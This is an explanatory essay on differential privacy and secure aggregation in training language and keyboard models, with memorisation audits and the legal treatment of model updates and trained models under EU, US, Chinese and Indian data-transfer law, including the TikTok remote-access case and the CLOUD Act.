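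For small models with millions of users, this can work well. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) covers more than 30 Gboard models with an $\varepsilon$ for each user between 0.994 and 13.69, at a $\delta$ of one in ten billion. It calls the privacy guarantee strong at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and reasonable at 10. By the calculation above, however, an $\varepsilon$ of 13.69 would allow an observer's certainty to rise from 50 to 99.9999 percent. Calling every model in this range "differentially private" would hide a very large difference in protection. Xu and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google had also used secure aggregation for two of its Gboard models.

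Google has since strengthened the privacy protection for a Gboard model without losing accuracy. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, measure privacy with zCDP, a related scale on which lower values also mean stronger privacy. Their new English model scores 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous one. By the standard conversion, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 8.3 to 4.7, a smaller proportional drop than in zCDP. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model had no significant effect on typing speed or on how often people changed its suggestions.

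The improvement came from controlling when each phone's data were used. The noise has to be large enough to protect the phone that takes part most often. Under the old system, participation depended partly on which phones were available, and one phone could take part up to eight times over 5,000 rounds. Collecting the data first let Google spread participation evenly and reduce the maximum to three. But the phones no longer do the training, and instead encrypt their training data and upload them to trusted hardware on a server. The new system has a stronger privacy guarantee but would fit less easily under a rule that raw data must stay on the device.

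### The cost for language models

Training a larger language model privately from scratch has so far meant a large loss of accuracy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights at $\varepsilon = 2$. Each of the 100,000 training steps combined about 518,000 passages of text to keep the noise small relative to the data. The researchers then prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and found no memorised continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

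VaultGemma answered 11 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40 percent correctly. On easy science questions, the scores were 52 and 71 percent. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Its guarantee also covers less than the $\varepsilon$ of 2 suggests. It protects individual passages of 1,024 tokens, but a document could appear in the training data up to seven times. Each copy counts separately, so if a document fits in one passage and appears seven times, the simple bound is an $\varepsilon$ of 14, with a larger $\delta$. A person mentioned in hundreds of documents has almost no formal protection.

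Private training can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and measured how many of their statements the real articles supported. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5 percent of statements from the privately trained VaultGemma and 50.4 percent from Gemma 3. The researchers also adapted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using recent articles on AI. Ordinary training raised its score from 32.9 to 37.7 percent, but after private training at $\varepsilon = 8$ its score was 31.6 percent, so the model gained nothing measurable from the new articles.

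In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. These thresholds would not apply directly to a large collection, because there were only 30 facts and private training works poorly on small datasets. Still, a model that can't reveal whether one document was in its training data also can't learn much that appears only in that document. This is a serious drawback for a hospital that wants a model to learn about rare diseases.

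Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether private training keeps a model from repeating contact details. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on data containing email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. Without protection, Llama 3.2 revealed 95 percent of the details repeated 20 times when the attacker had the preceding text. With private training at $\varepsilon = 5$, none of the four models revealed any in 9,600 attempts. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed the leaks in Llama but increased the share that Gemma 3 revealed from 62 to 83 percent when details appeared 50 times.

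The formal guarantee here protected single training examples, so for an address that appeared 50 times, the simple bound on $\varepsilon$ would be 250, which is too large to be useful. The tests show that noise can stop particular attacks even where the formal guarantee is too weak to rule them out, though Noor and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

| Model | What the guarantee protects | ε | Change in performance |
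|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, English, 2026 | One user's device | About 4.7 | No significant change in typing, compared with a model at about 8.3 |
| VaultGemma | A passage of 1,024 tokens | 2 | General knowledge: 40% to 11% |
| GPT-J, adapted to AI articles | A passage of 512 tokens | 8 | Supported statements: 37.7% to 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, adapted | One training example | 5 | Judging whether one sentence follows from another: 79% to 47% |
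| Gemma 2 2B, adapted | One training example | 5 | Same test: 87% to 74% |

The losses for Llama and Gemma 2 may be larger than necessary because Noor and colleagues used the same settings for private and ordinary training, with only 64 examples in each step. Larger batches would have made the noise smaller relative to the gradients. Gboard is close to the ideal case for private training because its models have at most about 10 million weights, learn common typing patterns and draw on millions of users, whereas a few hospitals adapting a language model to a few thousand letters would be close to the worst case.

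Ren and Zhang give a mathematical reason why longer training may not make up for the noise. With a fixed step size, their bound on the remaining error does not shrink to zero and grows with the square of the noise. They propose adding noise almost at right angles to the gradient, which interferes less with training. Their method targets gradient inversion, so it does not replace a limit on everything the finished model might disclose.

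### Which leaks each method stops

| What someone might learn | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| One node's update, as seen by the server | Hidden, if enough other nodes are honest | Protected only if the node adds enough noise before sending |
| Records reconstructed from the total | Harder to recover, with no guarantee | Limited by ε and δ |
| Whether a person was in the training data of a finished model | No protection | Limited by ε and δ |
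| Text that a finished model repeats | No protection | Limited by ε and δ, less so if the text appears many times |
| General facts about a group of people | No protection | No protection |

Systems combine the two methods because each reduces a risk that the other leaves. If the only protection is noise added by the server, the server sees every update first, and the people whose data is used have to trust it. If the nodes use only secure aggregation, the finished model can still memorise records. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting single updates for errors or sabotage. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post for the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the ICO advises organisations to combine federated learning with other protections where it could expose identifiable information, and not to assume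 that differential privacy makes the output anonymous.

Practical difficulties have limited the use of secure aggregation. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. In the new version, each phone sends its data in one encrypted message, and small committees of phones help the server decrypt only the noisy total. Google is introducing it to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, and runs it on trusted hardware as an extra safeguard.

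Secure aggregation and differential privacy do little to protect data that a user sends to a model to get an answer. A doctor who sends a scan to a model needs a result for that patient, so the server can't combine the scan with a hundred others first. Adding enough noise to hide the patient's condition from the server would also hide it from the model.

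## When the law still treats a derived result as personal data

Secure aggregation and noise reduce what a derived result discloses, but rarely to nothing, so a regulator has to decide how much a result can disclose and still count as anonymous. In the EU, a hospital can send anonymous results to any country without meeting the GDPR's conditions on transfers. If a result is personal data, the hospital needs an adequacy decision, standard contractual clauses or another ground in Chapter V to send it abroad, even if the result is a single line of text.

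### What makes a result personal

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In Nowak, a 2017 case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. Hourly counts of passers-by at a railway station relate to nobody in particular, but the same counts from the hallway of a home with one resident relate to that resident, and anyone with the address can probably find that person's name.

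Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The GDPR's preamble lists cost, time and available technology as factors, and it treats singling a person out as a form of identification. Deleting the name is not enough, because a line such as "male, 34, rare tumour", together with the name of a small town, may still single out one man to anyone who reads the local newspaper.

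Totals can also count as personal data, because comparing two monthly reports on a rare condition can reveal one new patient's stay. Anyone who knows who was admitted that month can then identify the patient. The legal status of the second report therefore depends partly on the first, and a filter that checks each report separately would miss the risk of identification.

### When a trained model is anonymous

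Nobody can look through billions of weights for a patient's name. In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition. The board answered no in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
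2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment has to account for all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. Publishing the weights therefore makes the assessment harder to pass, because "another person" could then be anyone with the hardware to run the model.

The EDPB leaves decisions about anonymity to national authorities, case by case, and expects them to start with the developer's documentation. The developer can cite steps taken to limit the personal data collected, make people harder to identify or prevent extraction, as well as tests against current attacks. The EDPB's list of such methods is neither compulsory nor complete. A presentation by the EDPB secretariat (EDPB, 2025) refers to older guidance that gives two ways to show anonymity: a full analysis of the identification risk,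 or evidence that nobody can single people out, link their records or infer facts about them.

The opinion does not give a numerical threshold for "insignificant." Suppose an attack can raise the chance that a particular person was in the training data from one in a hundred to one in three. A regulator could hardly call that insignificant for a model trained only on patients with HIV. But for a keyboard model trained on phones across a whole country, knowing that someone took part reveals almost nothing about them. A developer who reports an ε of 2 has given the regulator useful evidence, but under the opinion no value of ε is sufficient by itself.

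Hamburg's data-protection authority started from a different position. In July 2024 it argued that a large language model stores no personal data because its weights hold only fragments of words and the relationships between them. That describes the storage format accurately, but it is a poor general rule because some models can repeat long passages of their training text. The board's approach is slower and less predictable, but it at least depends on what people can get out of the model.

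Whether a model still contains personal data also determines how far unlawful training affects its later use. If it does, another company that deploys the model should first check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it. Authorities can still punish the unlawful training, and the GDPR still covers any personal data that users later type in. But a rule on training data that relied entirely on the definition of personal data would no longer apply to the finished model once it was anonymous.

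### Three places to look in federated learning

In June 2025, the AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, published a joint report on federated learning. According to the report, personal data may be present on each node, in what the nodes exchange, and in the resulting local and shared models.

Data protection law clearly applies at the node. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' scans is processing personal data, so it needs a legal basis and must inform people and secure the data, even if the scans never leave the hospital. Federated learning limits the data that other parties receive but not the data used on the node, so it meets only part of the data minimisation principle.

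According to the report, the controller should check whether anyone could extract information about a person from the exchanged weights or gradients. Reconstruction is described as difficult and in most cases may not be possible, so sending updates carries less risk than sending the dataset. But nobody should assume that the updates or the resulting model are anonymous. The controller has to assess them case by case when designing the system, and tell people about any risk of reconstruction.

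A developer who trains centrally has one finished model to assess, whereas a federated group also has to assess the local models its members exchange. These may need more attention than the final model, because a model just trained on a single hospital's records is more likely to disclose them.

The report describes the technology factually and is not an official policy position of the EDPS. Its advice still seems sound, given how much leakage varies with the model's first layer and the number of records in each update. However, the controller's question doesn't specify who would do the extracting.

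### EDPS v SRB

Three months later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case that depended on this detail. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited a bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on its treatment of them. It replaced their names with random codes. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, only the SRB could link the codes back to people. The SRB then passed comments to Deloitte, an outside adviser, and several of the people affected complained that nobody had told them.

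The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them, but a lower EU court disagreed in 2023. On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back (*Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The SRB therefore lost the appeal, although parts of the Court's reasoning supported each side.

The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that pseudonymised data can be personal data for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to inform people of their data's recipients depends on the controller's perspective at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the authors when it collected the comments, so the duty applied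 whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The ruling interprets the data-protection regulation for EU institutions rather than the GDPR. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the ruling also carries over to private companies.

### A foreign aggregator, read two ways

Suppose a hospital in Prague sends a model update every week to a developer in a non-EU country without an adequacy decision. The developer's server combines it with updates from other hospitals. Each update is based on 2,000 scans. The developer has no patient list, and its contract forbids it from trying to reconstruct the original data. Is the hospital transferring personal data?

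On a recipient-centred reading, Chapter V probably does not apply to sending the update abroad. The developer is in a similar position to Deloitte, and the update may contain even less that could identify someone than a coded comment, which at least contains one person's own words. If the developer has no realistic way to identify a patient, the update is not personal data in its hands, and sending it abroad poses little risk to the people Chapter V protects. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs is more cautious about coded data. On its blog, Privacy World, it argues that the sender still needs a legal basis for the disclosure, but that the recipient's inability to identify anyone should count in favour of allowing it.

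On a sender-centred reading, the hospital has the duties under Chapter V, so its own knowledge determines whether the update is personal data. It holds the scans behind the update, just as the SRB held the key to the codes. The Court judged the duty to inform from the controller's side, and a court could judge the duty to protect exported data the same way. The hospital would then need standard contractual clauses or another ground for the transfer, even if the developer could learn nothing from the update.

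The Court has not chosen between these readings for transfers, because the case was about informing people. The sender-centred analogy is also weaker for an update than for a comment, since the SRB could match a code to one name but the hospital cannot look up a patient in a sum over 2,000 scans. The hospital could, however, recalculate the update without that patient's scan and see how the numbers changed.

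The recipient-centred reading has a practical weakness: the legal status of the update depends on facts that can change without the hospital noticing. The developer usually chooses the model, so it may know exactly which layers leak. It might also acquire similar scans, which would help it guess what the originals looked like. In Breyer, a 2016 case about the internet addresses of website visitors, the Court treated a means of identification as unlikely to be used if the law prohibits it or it takes disproportionate effort. A contractual promise is weaker than a legal prohibition, especially if the hospital cannot check that the developer keeps it.

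Masked updates are a clearer test of whether a derived result is personal data. On the recipient-centred reading, the server holds no personal data until it adds up the updates, and perhaps not even then. On the sender-centred reading, the hospital has exported personal data in encrypted form, because it can still read the original.

A cautious hospital would follow the sender-centred reading. Contract clauses cost much less than a failed research project, and they give the hospital a ground for the transfer if its assessment later turns out to be wrong. A wrong assessment is more serious where national law forbids exporting the data altogether, because no contract can make that transfer lawful.

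### The dispute over the definition

The European Commission tried to write the relative approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have added three statements to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for everyone merely because someone can identify the person. It would not be personal for an organisation that has no means of identifying the person that it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might have such means.

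The last statement would have mattered most to an aggregator. An aggregator that could not reconstruct any scans from the updates could have passed them to a company with a better reconstruction attack, and its own copies would still have stayed outside the GDPR. The proposal might not have helped the hospital in Prague, because it assessed whether data was personal separately for each organisation, and the hospital knows its own patients.

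In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS, in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They cited a passage in EDPS v SRB in which data that seem impersonal become personal once they reach someone able to identify the person. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports a complaint about the drafting, that a definition should state what personal data are rather than what they are not.

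Privacy World replies that the Court had already adopted the relative approach and that the authorities' best objection concerns the wording of the last statement. It concedes that a test focused on identification could miss people whom a company tracks by a persistent code without learning their names. Business groups also wanted the new definition. Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), representing eleven member states, protested when member governments negotiating in the Council of the EU dropped it from a draft in February.

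The governments did not restore it. In April, the presidency's note to negotiators, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), instead proposed a new Article 29a, which would move parts of the existing identifiability test from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. The EDPB would also have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents people other than the controller from identifying someone. The presidency presented this as the follow-up to EDPS v SRB.

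Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, considers this worse than useless because the board that enforces the law would define the limits of its own jurisdiction. In the May draft he discusses, the relative test remained only in an explanatory recital, under which controllers and processors should consider their actual capabilities. The presidency replies that the board's opinion would not bind anyone directly and that interpretation should be left to independent regulators. Both arguments have merit, but neither text gives an engineer designing a federated system a clear threshold.

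On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed their negotiating position, which keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, and *Digitaler Omnibus*, the news site netzpolitik.org's collected coverage, described Parliament's camps as far apart in October. That coverage showed no further step in the negotiations up to 17 November. The May draft gave the EDPB twelve months after the law takes effect to write its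 opinion, so guidance might not arrive before 2028.

Another part of the package implies that models can contain personal data. Barczentewicz describes a proposed exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training incidentally. A developer who finds such data would have to erase them. If erasure is impossible or clearly disproportionate, for example because a model has memorised the data, the developer would have to protect them against further use or disclosure.

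### A US rule that covers anonymised data

A US federal rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), depends much more on who receives the data. It prohibits some data transactions and restricts others. According to CU Anschutz's guide for its researchers, *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, the rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and lists six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule covers access by "covered persons" affiliated with those countries. It was still in the federal code in July 2026, as eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* shows.

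The rule applies to large collections of sensitive data, even if the sender has encrypted, pseudonymised, de-identified or fully anonymised them, under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025). The threshold is more than 10,000 people over twelve months for health data and more than 100 for human genomes. A hospital that encrypted 20,000 patients' scans and kept the key would therefore still come under the rule if it stored the files with a Chinese-owned cloud company. In Europe, the company's inability to read the files might be enough to exempt them.

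The rule allows certain restricted transactions, including vendor contracts, if the American party follows security requirements from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Those requirements include masking, encryption and methods such as differential privacy. These privacy techniques can help make a restricted transaction lawful, but the rule still covers the data they protect.

It is less certain whether counts and updates meet the definition, which refers to a collection of sensitive personal data. A total of pneumonia cases is not obviously such a collection, even if it came from 50,000 records. An update from which someone could reconstruct 64 patients' records looks more like such a collection, though in an unusual format. If each update covered 64 different patients, the sender would pass 10,000 people with its 157th update.

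In the rule's example for trained models, a US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data, and the chatbot can reproduce that data when prompted. If the subsidiary licenses access to covered persons and knows or should know that they could retrieve the data, the licence is a prohibited transaction. This resembles the EDPB's test for queries, but also requires that the sender knows or should know the data could be retrieved.

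### China and India

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 excludes anonymised information, but only if nobody can identify a specific person from it or restore it to its original form. Data that identify someone only in combination with additional information are "de-identified" and remain personal information. The law has no equivalent of the EU's "reasonably likely" test, so an update is hard to defend as anonymised if even a difficult attack could recover a record from it. Coded findings about patients clearly remain regulated.

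Health data also count as sensitive. Under rules that China's internet regulator issued in March 2024, an organisation that exports sensitive information about at least 10,000 people in a calendar year generally needs a government security assessment. Below that number, it generally needs a standard contract or certification. China separately restricts the export of "important data", a category based on risks to national security, the economy or public health. Even fully anonymous national health statistics could fall into this category and still need approval.

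India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers data about an individual who is identifiable by or in relation to the data. It has no separate test for anonymised or pseudonymised data and does not specify whose ability to identify the person counts. The Act allows transfers abroad unless the government has restricted transfers to the destination country. It also exempts some research and statistical work that follows official standards and is not used to make decisions about a specific person. This exemption might help a group of hospitals more than arguing that gradients are not personal data.

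India's November 2025 rules add a power closer to data localisation. The government can require organisations it designates as "significant" to keep specified personal data in India, along with traffic data about how those data flow. A hospital whose edge node keeps scans in India could still break such a restriction if the node sends connection logs to a foreign maintenance company. The rules postponed these obligations by eighteen months. They do not specify whether a model trained on restricted data may leave India, which is probably the most important question for an AI developer.

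The table applies these laws to health data. The US column assumes that the recipient is a covered person.

| Output sent abroad | EU | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count covering many people | Usually anonymous, unless small or repeated counts expose someone | Unclear for a bare total | Not personal information if irreversible, but may be "important data" | Outside the Act if nobody is identifiable |
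| Coded finding about one patient | Personal for the hospital, perhaps not for the recipient | Covered once the collection exceeds the threshold | Sensitive personal information | Personal data if the patient is identifiable |
| Model update | Case by case; the sender's and recipient's positions may differ | Unclear; coverage more likely if records can be reconstructed | Depends on whether anyone could identify a person or restore a record | Depends on identifiability, with no specific test |
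| Trained model | Anonymous only if extraction and disclosure through queries are both insignificantly likely | Access prohibited if the sender knows or should know that it exposes bulk data | Same test as for an update | Same test as for an update |

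## Access from abroad to a node that stays at home

A hospital that sends no results abroad can still make a cross-border transfer if somebody abroad can log in to its local node. For example, if an engineer at a scanner manufacturer connects from another country and scrolls through a patient's scan, the engineer has received the whole examination, even though every file is still on the hospital's disk.

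### How outsiders reach a local machine

Vendors keep administrator accounts on the equipment they service because sending an engineer to every site is slow and expensive. An administrator can usually read and copy any file on the machine, add accounts and switch off the log. A hospital can disable the account until it needs help and then watch the session, but watching helps only if the person doing it understands the commands. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems through American "digital escorts". The escorts had security clearances and entered the commands themselves, but often lacked the expertise to judge them. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the report.

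Technical support can also expose raw data without a remote login. When a program crashes, it may save a copy of its memory for the vendor to examine. On a workstation used to read scans, that copy can contain a scan, and a hospital that sends such a copy to a support desk abroad has exported raw data.

Software updates are harder to supervise. An update can replace a program that deletes images with one that keeps them. Vendors sign their updates, and the node checks the signature before installing them, but a valid signature proves only who issued the update. In 2020, attackers hid code in a signed update to Orion, a network-management program from the US company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 organisations installed it. Refusing updates is also dangerous. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed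 two months earlier. Blocking outbound connections, as the on-premises radiology server does, is a better defence, because a compromised program then cannot send the images out.

Encryption protects stored files only from people who lack the key, and in many managed systems the vendor's key service holds it. A court or agency in the vendor's country, or in its parent company's, could also order the vendor to use any of these powers it has.

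Under the EDPB's guidelines, access from abroad counts as a transfer under EU law only when the data becomes available to a separate controller or processor outside the EU. A doctor who opens a scan on a work laptop at a conference in India is part of the hospital, so there is no transfer, although the hospital must still keep the data secure. The manufacturer's engineer works for a different company, so Chapter V applies. Two companies in the same corporate group also count as separate, as was the case at TikTok.

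### What TikTok's colleagues in China could see

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) examined TikTok's handling of European users' data from July 2020 to May 2023. During that time, TikTok stored the data in Singapore and the United States, and staff of its Chinese parent group, ByteDance, accessed some of it remotely from China. On 2 May 2025, the regulator announced fines totalling €530 million, of which €485 million was for failing to ensure that the data had equivalent protection in China and €45 million was for a privacy policy that neither named China nor mentioned the remote access. It also gave TikTok six months to comply with an order to end the transfers.

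According to the regulator's evidence in court, TikTok acknowledged that it was transferring personal data to China and that the data were being processed there. It also accepted that Chinese law protects data less well than EU law, and that standard contractual clauses alone cannot fix this because they do not bind the Chinese authorities.

TikTok argued that those authorities could not lawfully reach the data because Chinese law has a territoriality principle, under which officials can compel companies to hand over data stored in China but not data stored elsewhere and merely viewed from China. The Data Protection Commission replied that remote viewing involves processing on computers in China. A laptop must load a record into memory to display it. In *Data transfers at the Irish courts*, a podcast episode on the later judgment, Bateman explains that holding data even briefly in the memory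 of an engineer's laptop in Beijing counts as processing in China, and that TikTok had not assessed the risks of such temporary copies.

The regulator found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection. This finding concerned TikTok's own due diligence, so the regulator did not have to show that Chinese officials had obtained anything. TikTok's head of digital rights testified that no Chinese authority had ever asked the company for European users' data.

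Throughout the four-year inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it disclosed that it had discovered in February that some had been stored there, and said that it had since deleted the data. TikTok had been wrong about where its data were for most of the inquiry, and the regulator learned of this only from TikTok's disclosure. The 2025 decision covers only the remote viewing, so on 4 July 2025 the regulator opened a second inquiry into the storage. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that this second inquiry included an inspection at TikTok's offices.

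### The cost of cutting off access

TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to suspend the order in the meantime. Mulcahy (2025), the judge in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*, set out the evidence on both sides. TikTok said that staff in China could see only its less confidential data, which consisted of summary figures and the data needed to run the platform globally, including posts that anyone can view. It said that it had pseudonymised all of this in a way that prevented anyone from re-identifying users, and that NCC Group, an outside security company, monitored its controls. These controls were part of Project Clover, TikTok's programme for protecting European data.

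The regulator's technical expert replied that TikTok had not provided enough detail to assess the risks, and that he could not rule out access by the Chinese state. The regulator's expert on Chinese law, a professor in Seattle, rejected TikTok's reading of the territoriality principle, while two Chinese lawyers defended that reading.

To comply with the order, TikTok planned to remove access to data about individual users for its colleagues in China and to anonymise the summary figures, which suggests it did not consider summaries anonymous by default. It expected to move thousands of jobs out of China and not to regain full capacity until 2029. Its experts estimated $1.7 billion in lost profit contribution in Europe over three years and $3.1 billion in extra staff costs elsewhere in the group, together about eight times the fine. The regulator disputed these figures and argued that even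 losses on this scale would not threaten the group's stability.

These are a litigant's estimates, but the problem is general. A company whose daily work depends on remote access will find it harder to withdraw that access than to move a database. A hospital can avoid most of that difficulty by deciding, before it buys the scanner, who may log in.

The High Court suspended the order in November 2025. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, one condition was that TikTok tell its users about the regulator's decision in plain language. The regulator appealed, and on 30 April 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal, leaving the suspension in place. Matheson's *Raising the bar*, another law firm's account, reports that the court considered the risks to users in this case insignificant and the potential impact on TikTok "immense". But the court also made such suspensions harder to get.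 Where a regulator's decision protects large numbers of people, a company now needs a strong case that is likely to succeed at trial, and the cost of complying is not normally reason enough. The court did not decide whether TikTok had a strong case, because the High Court had already heard TikTok's full appeal.

### The outcome so far

Mulcahy (2026) gave the main judgment in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* [2026] IEHC 347 on 3 June 2026. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that he upheld both findings of infringement. TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data are adequately protected abroad, but the judge thought this unworkable. A company must carry out an adequate assessment and be able to show that it has done so. A regulator may examine the assessment for gaps and, if it finds one, can establish an infringement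 without itself studying the foreign country's law.

TikTok won on the remedy because the regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why pseudonymisation and the other Project Clover measures did not justify a different response. The judge cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question back to the regulator. TikTok can continue the transfers while the regulator decides, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. As of 30 June, the regulator was due to decide "in the coming period" whether to seek new sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026).

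The June judgment confirmed that the regulator was entitled to impose fines but left the amount for later, as McCann FitzGerald explain, so several reports were wrong to say that the court had upheld the €530 million fine. A second judgment, on the fines, followed on 30 June. On 29 July, the High Court referred four questions about Article 83, the GDPR's provision on fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. Newman (2026), in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*, had already reported that the EU's highest court would give guidance. The High Court has settled that TikTok broke the law, but the amount of the fine and the future of the transfers remained open at the end of July 2026.

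For an edge node, the findings of infringement matter more than the amount of the fine. A hospital that lets an engineer in China view scans needs an assessment that covers the engineer's laptop as well as the hospital's server, even if that server is in Prague. TikTok has built data centres in Dublin and elsewhere in Europe, but a rule that required only European storage would still let staff in China read the data in them.

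The engineer's country also matters. The regulator's 2025 list of places with an EU adequacy decision includes Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and, for companies that have joined the EU–US framework, the United States. An engineer in Tokyo could therefore view the scans without contract clauses. A localisation rule that prohibited all access from abroad would treat that engineer the same as one in Beijing, even though China is not on the list.

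### The CLOUD Act

The best-known law on obtaining data through a parent company is the US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. It requires a provider of communications or remote computing services to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. The Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored on a server in Dublin. US investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

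The CLOUD Act applies to requests in criminal investigations and does not allow bulk collection. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to get the content of files or messages. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is neither American nor living in the US and compliance could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the US. The UK and Australia have such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider has to rely on more general arguments about conflicting laws, which American judges weigh case by case.

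Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, such an order is not normally enough by itself to justify sending the data. Arthur Cox's *Data Transfers in 2025* notes that the EDPB adopted its final guidelines on such requests in June 2025. The guidelines also cover cases where a foreign parent receives the order and asks its European subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary needs its own legal basis and a ground under Chapter V, and the parent's obligations at home provide neither. The provider might then have to choose between disobeying an American court and breaking European law.

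In the EDPB's view, hiring the subsidiary is not in itself a transfer, even if the parent might one day receive an order. The hospital must still consider that risk when it chooses a provider, because the GDPR requires it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

For edge nodes, the outcome therefore depends mostly on what "control" means. If an American company sells a hospital a server and keeps no account, key or copy of the data, it has nothing to produce. If it can log in from Seattle and copy the hospital's scans, a US court could reasonably conclude that it controls them. Cases in between are less certain. For example, a company that can't read the scans might be able to write an update that lets it, but ordering a company to build a new means of access is a much bigger step than ordering it to hand over files it can already open.

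Other governments claim similar powers. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, which applies from August 2026, a prosecutor or judge in one member state can order a provider that serves the EU to hand over data, wherever the provider stores it. A hospital in Brazil that uses a European vendor therefore faces much the same problem as a hospital in Prague that uses an American vendor.

### Microsoft's testimony and the sovereign clouds

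On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. It asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. He added that Microsoft examined every request closely and resisted those without a proper legal basis.

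Critics quoted the first part of this answer far more than the second. The first part accurately described the law, and any American provider's lawyer would have had to say much the same. The second part is weaker evidence than it sounds, because courts can forbid providers from telling customers about an order, and outsiders mostly depend on the providers' own statistics. Still, Amazon has reported that since it began publishing such figures in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the US. For a typical hospital, a support engineer's carelessness is probably a greater risk than a federal prosecutor's demand for data.

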